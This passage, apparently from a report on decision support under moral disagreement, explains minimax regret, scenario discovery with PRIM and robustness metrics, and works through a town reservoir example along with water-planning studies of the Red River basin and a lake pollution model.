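People can also settle on a plan without agreeing on weights. The three council members who chose B by majority vote never had to state their weights. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that setting an AI's values through democratic representation runs into impossibility results like Arrow's. Those results didn't prevent the vote for B. A more practical worry is that the same minority may lose every time.

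The parties can instead look for a plan they all accept. Plan B meets both sides' performance thresholds. But if the company raises its threshold from 60 to 70, no plan passes. Each side has a reason to overstate its threshold, so someone has to judge which thresholds are genuine.

A third possibility is to change the options. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. They seem to have to divide it until they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. In the paper's model, a person splits a vague option into more specific versions. She doesn't expect the versions to be better on average than the original, but she can now pick the best of them. Sometimes one version beats every alternative on every value, and she can choose it without weighting the values.

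London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability if the person's uncertainty allows it. The guarantee is weak because the probability can be tiny. A version of plan A that timed its releases to suit spawning fish might help the river, but it would have to raise river health from 20 to 80 to match plan C. Their result on bargaining is more encouraging. Two parties who split a good evenly get half each, but if the good has two parts and each party cares about only one, both can get everything they want. This gain depends on the parties weighting values differently, so the same disagreement that prevents a common score can make a deal possible.

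### Three answers to moral disagreement

*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) sorts proposals in this area by how they use facts about who disagrees with whom.

A moral answer applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores those facts. Designers might use human rights, or the principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. This works only as far as people accept the principle. Everyone in the town may agree that the river has some value and still disagree over A and C.

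A compromise answer uses a procedure to find a fair result from people's conflicting views. Robinson puts voting and multi-objective optimisation in this category. Deliberation belongs there too, but only as a first step, since discussion may narrow a disagreement without ending it.

An epistemic answer treats people's views as evidence about what is morally right. In its most popular version, the system assigns each moral view a probability and picks the option with the highest expected moral value. Suppose that draining the river is a wrong of size 100 if the town has a duty to protect it, and that plan C wastes water worth 20 if the town has no such duty. The system then chooses C over A whenever it puts the probability of the duty above one in six. This is again a weighted sum, with the 100 and the 20 taking the place of the earlier value weights.

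Robinson finds moral answers the weakest and sees no clear winner between the other two. Robinson proposes choosing whichever carries the least moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and what would be lost. But comparing moral risks requires judging how bad each mistake would be, and Robinson leaves open how to weigh the risks.

People can also disagree about the method. They may disagree about a seatbelt law, then about whether a vote is the right way to decide, and then about how to settle that. Robinson concludes that the system has to start somewhere. This problem is more serious for the reply by procedure than the original objection, because it arises even if nobody mentions a weight. A town council has a practical advantage over a newly built AI, since the law already specifies who votes and how.

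### When one person can't settle the weights

All these answers treat each participant as having a view to contribute. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question this. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with its own weight and its own ranking. When she compares two options, she keeps two running totals:

- s⁺ adds up weight × advantage over the priorities that favour the first option;
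- s⁻ does the same for the priorities that favour the second.

If s⁺ + s⁻ is small, little is at stake and she is indifferent. If the sum is large but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is small by comparison, she is in conflict. A weighted objective keeps only the difference, so it treats both cases as near-ties.

With the reservoir scores divided by 100, Plan A leads Plan C by 0.45 on supply, and C leads A by 0.60 on the river. For a councillor who gives supply a weight of 0.55, s⁺ = 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 and s⁻ = 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27. The difference is about 4 percent of their total. In one set of simulations, Flanigan and Si count anything under 25 percent as conflict when enough is at stake. By that standard, anyone with a supply weight between about 0.44 and 0.69 is in conflict over A and C. That range includes both the company at 0.6 and the anglers at 0.5, although the advisor treated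 each as having a clear answer.

There is some evidence that people experience this. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study in which participants talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen of the 20 showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was difficult, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. The smaller figure is stronger evidence, because the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech.

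Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when a program requires people to answer even if they are undecided. When undecided, the simulated people flipped a coin, followed their most important priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The program's estimates of their weights were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. Decisions based on these estimates were usually still good, with an average regret of at most 2.6 percent of the typical range between the best and worst choices. In the worst cases, regret reached 17 to 39 percent of the maximum range, depending on how people handled indecision.

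In simulations, allowing people to answer "I can't decide" made the program's estimates of their weights more accurate. At moderate levels of indecision, a program that used these answers had a total error across the five weights of 0.014 after 100 questions. The error was 0.34 when the program discarded undecided answers, and 0.16 when people always answered decisively and exactly as the program assumed. Asking people to distinguish indifference from conflict made almost no further difference. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might say they can't decide just to avoid the effort of thinking.

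Some priorities don't show up in single comparisons. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who cares mostly about equal treatment and slightly about family, and who chooses who should receive a benefit in each of two cases. Equal treatment favours neither person in either case on its own, so the program learns only the family preference and gives both benefits to the relative. Similarly, a councillor who wants two villages to take turns going short of water can't express that by answering "Which village should go short this summer?"

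## Regret analysis and scenario discovery applied to value weights

An advisor faces much the same problem whether one councillor can't settle on a supply weight or two councillors won't agree on one. In both cases, it has a range of weights instead of a single number. Regret analysis measures how far each plan could fall short across that range. Scenario discovery identifies the part of the range where a given plan does badly.

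### Regret over a range of weights

Call the list of options M, and let W be the set of value weights that anyone in the dispute might hold. In symbols, the regret of option a at weights w is

R(a, w) = max u(b, w) − u(a, w), where b runs over every option in M.

The minimax regret rule minimises the largest regret of a, which is the highest value of R(a, w) over all w in W. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) applies this definition to decisions that an automated system recommends to a user, and describes the largest regret as the loss if an adversary could choose the user's preferences from the set.

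If W covers every supply weight from 0 to 1, the reservoir plans have these regrets:

| Plan | Regret at supply weight 0 | Regret at 4/7 | Regret at 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 1.4 | 25 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| D | 35 | 6.4 | 30 | 35 |

The rule picks plan B, which no weighted sum would pick, because B is never as far behind as the other plans can be.

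The largest regret always falls at an end of the range because each plan's score is a straight line in the supply weight. The best available score follows C's line, which slopes down, until the weight reaches 4/7, and then follows A's line, which slopes up, so it bends upwards at 4/7. Subtracting B's straight line to get B's regret leaves that bend in place, and a curve that only bends upwards has its highest point at one end. B's regret falls steadily from 30 at one end of the range to 1.4, then climbs to 25 at the other.

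With more objectives, the ends of the range become the corners of the set of weights. *On the Variation of Max Regret* (Wilson, 2023) shows that software needs to check only those corners to find a plan's largest regret. If the parties rule no weights out, each corner puts all the weight on one objective, so a plan's largest regret is its worst shortfall from the best plan on any single objective. Plan A's largest regret is 60 points, because its river score is 60 points below plan C's.

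Using an unrestricted range therefore means judging plans by how they look to people who care about only one thing, and the town may have no such people. If the range runs from the anglers' 0.5 to the company's 0.6, the largest regrets are 7.5 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, and the rule picks C. If it runs from 0.4 to 0.8, the largest regrets are 18, 14 and 24, and the rule picks B again. Someone has to decide whose weights belong in the range, and that decision can change the recommendation just as choosing a single weight can.

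The 2012 paper is about a single user whose true preferences the system doesn't know. No single weight is the true one for both the company and the anglers, so their regret is closer to a complaint. Under plan B, people who cared only about the river could complain of 30 lost points, and people who cared only about supply could complain of 25. Minimax regret keeps the largest complaint as small as possible, which many people would find fair. But it works only if the complaints are comparable and everyone agrees on which alternatives people may complain about not getting.

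### Adding a plan to the list

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, call the list of options the menu. Regret measures how far an option falls short of the best one on the menu, so adding an option can change the regret of every option already on it.

Suppose the anglers propose plan F, which scores 10 for supply and 100 for the river. No plan dominates it, though few households would accept a supply of 10. The best river score rises from 80 to 100, and the largest regrets become 80 for A, 50 for B, 45 for C, 55 for D and 80 for F. The rule now picks C instead of B, so the anglers have changed the recommendation by proposing a plan more extreme than either.

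The company can use the same tactic by proposing plan G, which scores 100 for supply and 0 for the river. C's largest regret then rises to 55 while B's stays at 50, so the recommendation returns to B, even though neither B nor C has changed at any point. A weighted sum on fixed scales is immune to this tactic, although it would recommend F to anyone with a supply weight below about 0.36.

The rule's behaviour has some justification. If the town really could bring the river up to 100, the anglers would have a stronger complaint about plan B than if 80 were the limit. So the menu should include F if it's a serious option but not if it's a bargaining move, and somebody has to judge which it is. An advisor can at least recompute the recommendation with each plan removed in turn and report any change.

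The menu can also shrink over time. Suppose plan F needs a strip of land that the town can buy only until June. In May the council compares the first four plans and F, chooses C and does not buy the land. In July an official reruns the analysis with the four plans that remain, and the rule picks B. The council has reversed itself without learning anything new about the water or anyone's values.

Halpern and Leung prove that such reversals can't happen if the decision-maker learns nothing new and keeps forgone opportunities in the menu when calculating regret. In their example, a student keeps putting off studying for an exam if she measures regret only against the plans still open to her, but not if she includes the ones she has passed up. When new information arrives, keeping the old options is still necessary to prevent reversals but no longer enough. The usual objection is that it's irrational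 to care about options that are gone. If the town keeps them for the sake of consistency, its choice between two plans that the council could adopt tomorrow depends on a plan that nobody can carry out.

### Changing the scale

If F and G were off the list and the engineers had scored river health out of 25 instead of 100, every river score would be a quarter of what it was, although the river itself would be the same. The largest regrets would be 15 for A, 25 for B, 45 for C and 30 for D, so the rule would pick A.

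This happens because regret is measured in river points at one end of the weight range and in supply points at the other. The rule takes the larger number, so it treats a lost river point as exactly as bad as a lost supply point. An analyst who left the weights open to avoid that comparison still makes it by choosing the scales.

The comparison can be rough, though. If a river point counts for k supply points, the largest regret is 60k for A, 45 for C, and the larger of 30k and 25 for B. Plan B has the smallest of these for any k between 5/12 (about 0.42) and 1.5. By contrast, a weighted sum switches straight from A to C at a k of 0.75. A council might agree only that a river point is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 supply points, but that would be enough for minimax regret to recommend B.

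In Wilson's example, a change of scale as ordinary as switching from euros to cents reverses the rule's choice. A manufacturer is choosing between two versions of a product. The first scores 20 for reputation and earns 2 euros a unit; the second scores 44 and earns 1 euro. The manufacturer has already said that a reputation score of 20 with a profit of 2 euros is at least as good as a score of 24 with 1 euro, which rules out some weights. With profit in euros, the largest regrets are 4 for the first version and 1 for the second, so the rule picks the second. With profit in cents, they are about 19 and 100, so it picks the first.

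Normalising only moves the problem to the choice of how to normalise, as it did for weighted sums. Wilson's examples include whether to divide by the range or the standard deviation, whether to drop outliers, and how far back to go in historical data. Wilson proposes calculating each option's largest regret under each of a set of reasonable scales and reporting how much it varies. The range of k above does this for the reservoir.

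Scale matters much less once the parties have narrowed the weights. Wilson proves that if no weight can vary by more than a fraction δ, changing the scales can't alter the ratio between two options' largest regrets by more than a factor of 1 + δ. Between the anglers' view and the company's, the supply weight varies by a fifth and the river weight by a quarter, so the factor is 1.25. Within that range, B's largest regret is 1.67 times C's, and A's is 2.5 times C's. Both ratios stay above 1 when divided by 1.25, so C remains the recommendation in any units, provided the parties' trade-offs stay the same when the units change. Unfortunately, the rule is least sensitive to scale when people nearly agree, and in a wide dispute it needs a common scale that someone can defend to both sides.

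Another approach is to ask people for their weights and combine the answers. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) applied this to heart transplants in the United States. Participants compared hypothetical results of the whole allocation system, such as deaths on the waiting list and success after surgery. Each answer ruled out some weights, and after about 40 questions a program estimated that person's weights. The researchers merged the estimates into one weighted objective and searched for the policy that maximised it. Their policy reached 95 percent of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66 percent for the current policy.

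The missing 5 percent is the regret at the merged weights only, so a participant with very different weights can't use it to judge the policy. For her it matters more that the new policy beat the current one on nearly every objective, since that is an improvement at almost any weights. Zilberstein and colleagues asked about hypothetical results so that the learned weights would still apply if donor supply or medical practice changed which policies were possible. This is an advantage over minimax regret, because a policy's largest regret has to be recalculated whenever the set of possible policies changes.

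### How scenario discovery works

Minimax regret boils each plan down to one number. Scenario discovery keeps more detail. ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, describe it as working backwards from results to the inputs that could have caused them. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The analyst draws many combinations of the uncertain conditions. A common scheme, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each condition's range into as many equal intervals as there are runs and puts exactly one run in each interval.
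2. **Mark failures.** A simulation calculates the plan's result in each case, and the analyst marks the cases in which the plan fails. Failing can mean missing a performance threshold or having a high regret.
3. **Peel.** An algorithm starts with a box that contains every case. It cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box, and then repeats. At the end it tests whether putting a slice back would help.
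4. **Report.** The analyst chooses one of the boxes and states it as a rule, such as "rainfall down by a tenth or more".

The usual algorithm for the third step is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999). US federal planners have since used it in planning for the Colorado River. The method is called "patient" because it removes only a little data at a time, which limits the damage from any one bad cut.

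Two fractions describe the quality of a box:

- Coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures
- Density = failures inside the box ÷ all cases inside the box

A box misses many failures if its coverage is low, and includes many cases that aren't failures if its density is low. Analysts also want a rule people can understand, which they usually judge by how many conditions it has. In an illustration by Lempert, a scenario with two driving forces has 82 percent coverage and 75 percent density.

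*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Lima Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) used the method to find where planting more greenery would fail to reduce stress. The study combined a model of emotional responses, based on an outdoor experiment in Lisbon, with detailed data on Copenhagen. Greenery was generally associated with lower stress, but it helped less in dense or crowded places and for extraverted people. A planner can act on these differences more easily than on a citywide average.

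These quality measures trade off against each other. The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* runs PRIM on data from a 2010 study with 882 cases, 89 of them of interest. The first box contains 45 cases, all of interest, so its density is 100 percent, but its coverage is only 51 percent and its rule has six conditions. The analyst could instead accept a looser box from earlier in the peeling, which would contain more of the 89 cases but also more cases that are not of interest.

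Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, points out that scenario discovery has several objectives, but analysts solve it with an algorithm built for one. PRIM searches for high density, and the analyst trades off coverage and simplicity afterwards. That trade-off can matter to the people the plan affects, since households that would run out of water in the missed cases will probably care more about coverage than the agency that pays for false alarms does.

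### Searching over the weights

The same search works if some of the sampled conditions are value weights or other numerical value judgements, such as the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one.

Suppose the town wants to know who would have serious grounds to object to plan A, and counts a regret above 15 as serious. When the supply weight w is below 4/7, plan A's regret is (80 − 35w) − (20 + 70w) = 60 − 105w. This exceeds 15 exactly when w is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

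PRIM would find roughly the same answer by trimming the range in steps. With weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 43 percent of the cases are failures. Cutting off the top tenth of the range leaves the box "below 0.9", with a density of 48 percent. Each further cut removes the top tenth of what remains and raises the density, and after eight cuts the box is "below 0.43", with a density of nearly 100 percent. A ninth cut would remove some of the failures, reducing coverage to about 90 percent. An analyst who wanted a round number might instead report "below 0.5", which has full coverage and a density of (3/7) ÷ (1/2), or about 86 percent.

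In this small case the algebra is quicker and exact. PRIM is useful when the analyst varies weights and physical conditions together, because then no one can solve for the boundary by hand. The analyst might find that A has high regret only when the supply weight is below 0.5 and rainfall drops by a tenth. The company and the anglers would then know that their disagreement matters mainly in dry years.

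PRIM can only cut along one condition at a time, so it has to approximate a slanted boundary with steps, as ter Horst and colleagues show. This matters particularly for weights. With three or more objectives, the boundary between two plans in the space of weights is usually slanted, because it depends on how the weights compare with each other. When ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that can cut at an angle, it did no better than PRIM and its main rival. They also expected slanted rules to be harder to explain, because a rule that adds up multiples of economic growth, fuel price and investment risk means little to most people. Value weights may be an exception. "A point of supply is worth less than three quarters of a point of river health" is a slanted rule in two weights, and it is easier to argue about than "the supply weight is below 0.43".

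The analyst must also choose how to sample the weights, and no choice is neutral. Plan A fails in 43 percent of cases when the weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It fails in 7 percent if the analyst samples only from 0.4 to 0.8, on the grounds that nobody in the town holds more extreme views. Under the same definition of failure, it fails in 36 percent if the weights are spread evenly after each objective is rescaled so that the best of the four plans gets 100 and the worst 0. A reader who sees only "plan A fails in 7 percent of cases" might think it nearly safe, although the anglers may make up half the town. The boundary is at 3/7 in every case, so an advisor should report that and omit the percentage unless it can justify the sampling.

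Averaging over sampled weights is even worse. Suppose an advisor draws a thousand supply weights evenly between 0 and 1, scores every plan at each weight, and recommends the plan with the highest average. Each plan's score is a straight line in the weight, so its average score equals its score at the average weight, which is 0.5. The recommendation is therefore the same as if the advisor had used only a supply weight of 0.5, even though the method appears to consider every view.

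### Why measures of robustness disagree

Analysts also have to choose a measure when they test plans in many futures. Suppose the engineers simulate the water supply under plans A, B and C in four futures. Plan A runs the reservoir low, so it does very well until there is a drought.

| Plan | Wet | Average | Dry | Drought | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret | Futures with at least 55 |
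|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 45 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 35 | 2 of 4 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 58 | 35 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 3 of 4 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 50 | 0 of 4 |

A has the best expected value when every future counts equally, C has the best worst case, and B has the smallest maximum regret and passes the threshold in the largest share of futures. All four are common measures of robustness, and none is defined in terms of the river, so their results differ only because they treat uncertainty differently.

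McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain such disagreements by splitting every measure into three steps. First, the analyst keeps the results as they are or converts them into regrets or into passes and fails. Second, the analyst selects which futures to count, such as all of them or only the worst. Third, the analyst combines the results for those futures into one number, for example by averaging. Expected value and worst case differ at the second step, because expected value uses all four futures and worst case uses only one. Expected value and the threshold share differ at the first step, because the threshold share converts the results into passes and fails.

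Two measures tend to agree if they use similar steps, or if the same plan does better in most futures. None of the four measures in the table could rank a plan below one that it beat in every future. The measures can rank A and C in different orders because A does much better than C when it's wet and much worse in a drought.

McPhail and colleagues tested this explanation on three cases: the water supply of southern Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an imaginary Dutch river. For each pair of measures, they counted how often the two ranked a pair of options in the same order. In Adelaide, with 72 options and 125 futures, expected value and minimax regret agreed on 95 percent of pairs, but expected value and worst case agreed on only 41 percent. Many of the options never met demand in the worst future, so they tied on the worst-case measure but still differed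 on the others. In the other two cases, expected value and worst case agreed on at least 90 percent of pairs.

Agreement was usually lowest for measures of the shape of the results, such as how sharply they peak. One such measure agreed with expected value on 9 percent of pairs in Adelaide. McPhail and colleagues found that the final step, combining the results into one number, affected agreement most.

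The high figures are encouraging for planners who use the common measures, but two measures that agree on 95 percent of the 2,556 pairs formed by 72 options still disagree on more than 100. Those disagreements could be among the leading options, which matter most because the town will adopt only one plan. McPhail and colleagues also left one measure out of this comparison, the share of futures in which an option passes a threshold, though they discuss it elsewhere in the paper.

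They advise choosing the measure to fit the decision. They recommend a threshold-based measure for a city that must not run out of water, and regret when the worry is paying for infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary. They also say that the choice depends on how severe a failure would be and on the decision-maker's attitude to risk. In a dispute, a failure harms some parties more than others. A water company with insurance may be content with expected value, while a farmer whose orchard would die in a single drought has reason to insist on the worst case. An advisor that ranks plans by "robustness" without naming the measure favors one of them without disclosing it.

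### What a threshold leaves out

The share of futures in which a plan passes a threshold is a simple count, but the choice of threshold can make any of the three plans the most robust. At a supply threshold of 40, plan C comes first because it passes in all four futures. At 55, B comes first with three. At 80, A comes first with two, and the others never pass.

Thresholds on several objectives can be just as decisive. With the original scores for the four reservoir plans, only plans B and D qualify if the council requires at least 60 for supply and at least 45 for the river. If it raises the river threshold to 55, no plan qualifies.

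The first pair of thresholds also treats B and D as equally acceptable, though B is better on both objectives. A threshold of 60 gives great importance to the step from 59 to 60 and none to any improvement from 60 to 90. This is right for some quantities. Fish may die below a certain flow and gain little from extra water above it, and a hospital needs a minimum supply. But if 60 is only a round number from an early draft, it will rule out plans for no good reason.

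An empty result is useful to the parties if the advisor explains which changes to the thresholds would admit a plan. With thresholds of 60 and 55, the council could admit plan B by lowering the river threshold by 5 points, or plan C by lowering the supply threshold by 15. If the company says that 5 points is obviously the smaller concession, it is again assuming that a point of river health and a point of supply are worth the same.

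An advisor can show the results for every threshold instead of choosing one. For each plan, it would plot how the share of futures that pass changes with the level of supply required. A household that needs 40 and a factory that needs 80 could then read their results off the same chart, and each could see that the other has reason to prefer a different plan.

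## What simulation studies of water planning show

A chart like that needs a simulated result for every plan in every future. Four plans and four futures fit in a small table, but a river with several reservoirs has a vast number of possible operating rules. For such cases water planners use many-objective robust decision making, which joins the computer search for a Pareto set to the kind of stress-testing that RAND did in California. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, set it out in six steps:

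1. Ask the parties for their objectives, the actions open to them, the constraints and the uncertainties, and choose a model of the system.
2. Write several problem framings from the answers.
3. Search for the Pareto set of each framing, using a best guess about the uncertainties, and show the parties the trade-offs.
4. Ask the parties for their performance thresholds.
5. Count how often each option meets all the thresholds in futures drawn from the best guess.
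6. Repeat the count in a much wider range of futures.

Analysts can then use scenario discovery to find what the failures have in common. If too few options survive, the parties go back to step 4 and relax a threshold, or to step 2 and reframe the problem.

The parties state their thresholds only after they have seen the trade-offs. Anglers who had never seen the reservoir table might insist on a river score of 80, then accept 50 when they learned that 80 would halve the town's water supply. But a party that has seen the table also knows exactly how far to overstate its threshold to rule out a plan.

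Planners get the least help with step 2. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) reviews the established methods and finds that they list the parts a framing must have but give little guidance on how to put one together efficiently. A study of a river in Vietnam shows how much can go wrong at this step.

### Four ways to measure success on the Red River

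In the Red River basin, the operators of the four largest reservoirs upstream of Hanoi have reasons to keep them full, because higher water generates more electricity and farms in the delta need irrigation in the dry season. But during the monsoon they need empty space to catch floods. Dikes protect Hanoi up to a river level of 13.4 metres.

In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) compared four framings that had the same three goals (hydropower, water supply and flood protection) but different measures of success.

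| Framing | Simulations | Hydropower and water supply | Flood protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50 runs of 20 years | 20-year average in the worst run | Average damage score over 20 years, in the worst run |
| Worst first percentile | 1,000 runs of 1 year | Result in a 1-in-100 bad year | Height of the 100-year flood; recovery time in a 1-in-100 bad year |
| Expected value | 1,000 runs of 1 year | Average result | Height of the 100-year flood; average recovery time |
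| Expected value and variability | 1,000 runs of 1 year | Average result, plus how much hydropower varies from year to year | Same as for expected value |

The damage score in the first framing converts the river level at Hanoi into points. It is zero up to 6 metres, rises linearly to 11.25 metres, and then rises with the fourth power of the level. Vietnam's central flood committee suggested this function, and stakeholders supplied the two alarm levels. Quinn and colleagues meant the function to be extremely cautious.

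The other three framings replace the damage score with two separate measures: how far the 100-year flood rises above 11.25 metres, and how long the river takes to fall back once it has passed 6 metres. The search rejected any policy under which the 100-year flood would top the dikes.

An operating policy here is a formula that sets each reservoir's release based on the amount of water in each of the four reservoirs, the total inflow and the day of the year. Borg, the evolutionary algorithm from the Texas study, adjusted the formula's 176 variable numbers to find each framing's Pareto set. For three of the framings, this took 1.7 million hours of computing time.

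Quinn and colleagues then ran each resulting policy again on a set of artificial river flows 100 times larger than the set used in the search, to see whether the results held up. They also scored every policy on the measures from all four framings. For example, they scored a policy designed for the worst case on its average hydropower and its 100-year flood.

### Why the cautious framing let the city flood

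The worst-case framing produced policies that were much less cautious about floods than its designers intended. Under several of them, the 100-year flood would overtop Hanoi's dikes. Those same policies did well on every hydropower measure because they kept the reservoirs fuller.

One cause was averaging damage over each 20-year run, which meant that dry years could mask a severe flood. A policy that causes 5 units of damage every year has the same average as one that causes none for nineteen years and 100 in the twentieth, though only the second has a catastrophe. The steep part of the damage function was meant to prevent this by making large floods count for much more, but it didn't always do so. Taking the worst of 50 such averages didn't solve the problem either, because the damage within each run had already been averaged.

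The steep curve also made the score erratic. The worst of 50 runs depends on which extreme floods happen to be in the sample, and a larger sample usually contains a worse one. In the retest, damage scores rose sharply for policies from every framing. Their order also changed, and some policies that had looked poor now looked good, so the search had been ranking policies partly by luck. The worst-case measure caused less trouble for hydropower, which can't fall below a fixed minimum, than for floods, which have no fixed maximum.

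Policies from the worst-first-percentile framing kept the 100-year flood below the top of the dikes in both sets of flows. They also had low damage by the other framing's score, although the search was not optimizing for that score. The tradeoff was that they generated less electricity.

More surprisingly, the policies from the expected-value framing protected Hanoi less well in the retest than in the search, even though this framing used the same measure of the 100-year flood. Quinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the search tuned the policies too closely to the flows in its sample. Measuring hydropower and water supply by their averages had therefore made the flood results less reliable. An earlier study of the same four reservoirs, *Implications of Preference and Problem Formulation on the Operating Policies* (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2016), found that success on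 new flows depends at least as much on how analysts formulate the objectives as on how well they optimise.

Quinn and colleagues also compared a compromise policy from each of the two risk-averse framings. Under the worst-case compromise, operators hold back most of the water early in the monsoon, which keeps the river at Hanoi low. Then the large reservoirs fill and have to spill, and the river rises fast while a smaller reservoir still has room. Under the worst-first-percentile compromise, operators release more water from the start. The river is higher on ordinary monsoon days, usually levelling off at about 6 metres, but it tops the dikes only when all the storage is full. An official who compared the two policies over an ordinary year would probably prefer the worst-case compromise.

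### Value weights inside a measure

Changing the weights between electricity and flood protection would not have exposed this problem, because the user would only have moved among policies that came from the same damage score. Putting all the weight on flood protection gives the best flood policy in the worst-case set, which still overtops the dikes more often than the best flood policy in the worst-first-percentile set, though both do so rarely.

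The damage score itself contains value weights. It gives one day at 11.25 metres 75,000 points, about the same as two days at 8.6 metres. A household on low ground outside the dikes and a household behind them could reasonably disagree about that ratio, but they would not see it if their advisor showed them only a column headed "flood damage".

Splitting the score in two revealed a conflict. The policies that best limit the largest floods also let the river rise above 6 metres more often, which keeps the dikes under pressure for longer. Once people have both figures, they can debate which problem matters more.

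The replacement measures also involve value choices. Quinn and colleagues assumed that the stakeholders wanted protection against at least the 100-year flood, but someone who cared mainly about the 500-year flood might rank the policies differently. Quinn and colleagues suggest simulating the finished policies over more years to estimate such rarer events. How a measure discourages bad years matters too. Minimising the year-to-year variation in hydropower penalises unusually good years as well as bad ones, and it reduced average electricity generation more than designing for the 1-in-100 bad year did.

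Consulting people at the start did not prevent the mistake. A Vietnamese ministry wanted conservative policies, the flood committee suggested the damage function, and the researchers did as they were asked. They found the mistake only when they scored the policies on measures that nobody had used to design them. An AI advisor could run the same check by designing policies under two or three rival measures of each objective and reporting any recommendation that does badly on a measure it wasn't designed for. The check can only compare measures that someone has thought of.

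### One utility function against five objectives

Singh and colleagues studied an imaginary lake beside an imaginary town. The town profits from activities that release phosphorus into the water, and with too much phosphorus the lake turns eutrophic, which means that algae take over. If X is the phosphorus in the lake in year t, the standard form of the model is

X(t+1) = X(t) + a(t) + X(t)^q / (1 + X(t)^q) − bX(t) + natural inflow.

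Here a is the pollution the town allows, the fraction is the phosphorus that returns to the water from the lake bed, and bX is the amount the lake removes. Singh and colleagues set b at 0.42 and q at 2. With no further inflow, the lake clears itself as long as X is below about 0.54. Above that level, the lake bed returns phosphorus faster than the lake removes it, so X climbs to about 1.84 and stays there even if the town stops all pollution.

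The first two framings had a single objective, the town's utility over 100 years. Utility was the benefits of polluting minus the damage from phosphorus, discounted by 2 percent a year, so a gain fifty years away counts for about 36 percent of the same gain today. The rate at which profit offsets damage and the discount rate are both value weights, and both were fixed before the search began. One framing ignored uncertainty, while the other maximised expected utility using a best-guess probability distribution for the natural inflow.

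The third framing had five objectives: expected utility, low phosphorus, the utility of people living now, the utility of people living later, and reliability, meaning how often the lake stays below the critical level. The search found 399 strategies. The strategy that ignored uncertainty had a reliability of only 11 percent when the inflow varied, so Singh and colleagues dropped it. They compared the expected-utility strategy with three of the 399.

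| Strategy | Expected utility | Low phosphorus | Meets thresholds under the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum expected utility | 104 | 1 | Never |
| High utility, from the set of 399 | 93 | 12 | Always |
| Compromise, from the set of 399 | 62 | 59 | Always |
| Lowest phosphorus, from the set of 399 | 5 | 100 | Never |

(The scores give each strategy's position within the range of the 399, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. The first strategy lies just outside the range.)

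The table shows the council how extreme the choice becomes when it is based on a single objective. The strategy that maximises expected utility gives the town almost the dirtiest lake of all the options, and someone who saw only that strategy couldn't tell.

The last column is less informative because thresholds often exaggerate small differences. The expected-utility strategy achieved about 98 percent reliability and the threshold was 99, so its result was "never" instead of "always".

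In the final step, Singh and colleagues replaced the best guess with nine distributions of natural inflow, combining three means with three levels of variation, and drew 10,000 futures from each. The lake collapsed in 2 of the 90,000 futures under the compromise strategy. Under the expected-utility strategy, it collapsed in 30,000, each time within twenty years.

That 33 percent failure rate depends on the sampling, as do the failure rates for value weights. The 30,000 failures are exactly the futures with the highest of the three mean inflows, so the useful finding is that the lake collapses if the natural inflow averages 0.03 when the town has planned for 0.02.

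The result also gives less support to using multiple objectives than it first appears to. The high-utility strategy came from the same five-objective search, and its performance collapsed in the same 30,000 futures. The extra objectives added a safe strategy to the list, but somebody still had to choose it. The comparison also put expected utility at a disadvantage, because the high-utility strategy was designed only for the best-guess distribution. Maximising expected utility across all nine distributions might have produced a safer strategy, but the analyst would have had to decide how probable each distribution was, which deep uncertainty rules out.

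Singh and colleagues chose the compromise without negotiation, by picking the strategy whose worst score across the five objectives was highest. They describe this rule as ad hoc, and like the rules in the reservoir example, it depends on the ranges used to scale the scores. They also found that strategies close to the compromise were much less robust. A council that adopted the compromise and then negotiated small changes could lose that robustness, so an advisor should test the amended plan again.

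### Judging a strategy from another standpoint

All five imaginary groups in that study agreed about how the lake works. In many disputes the parties disagree about that too, and their beliefs tend to go with their values. In *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, Lempert and Turner (2020) solved a version of the lake problem once for each of three worldviews, then judged each set of solutions from the standpoint of the other two.

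The worldviews come from cultural theory, which sorts people partly by how they see nature. Roughly, hierarchists think that experts can manage nature within limits, egalitarians think it is fragile, and individualists think it will recover from most things. Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, describe how Lempert and Turner turned these attitudes into a model. Each worldview determines three parts of the problem:

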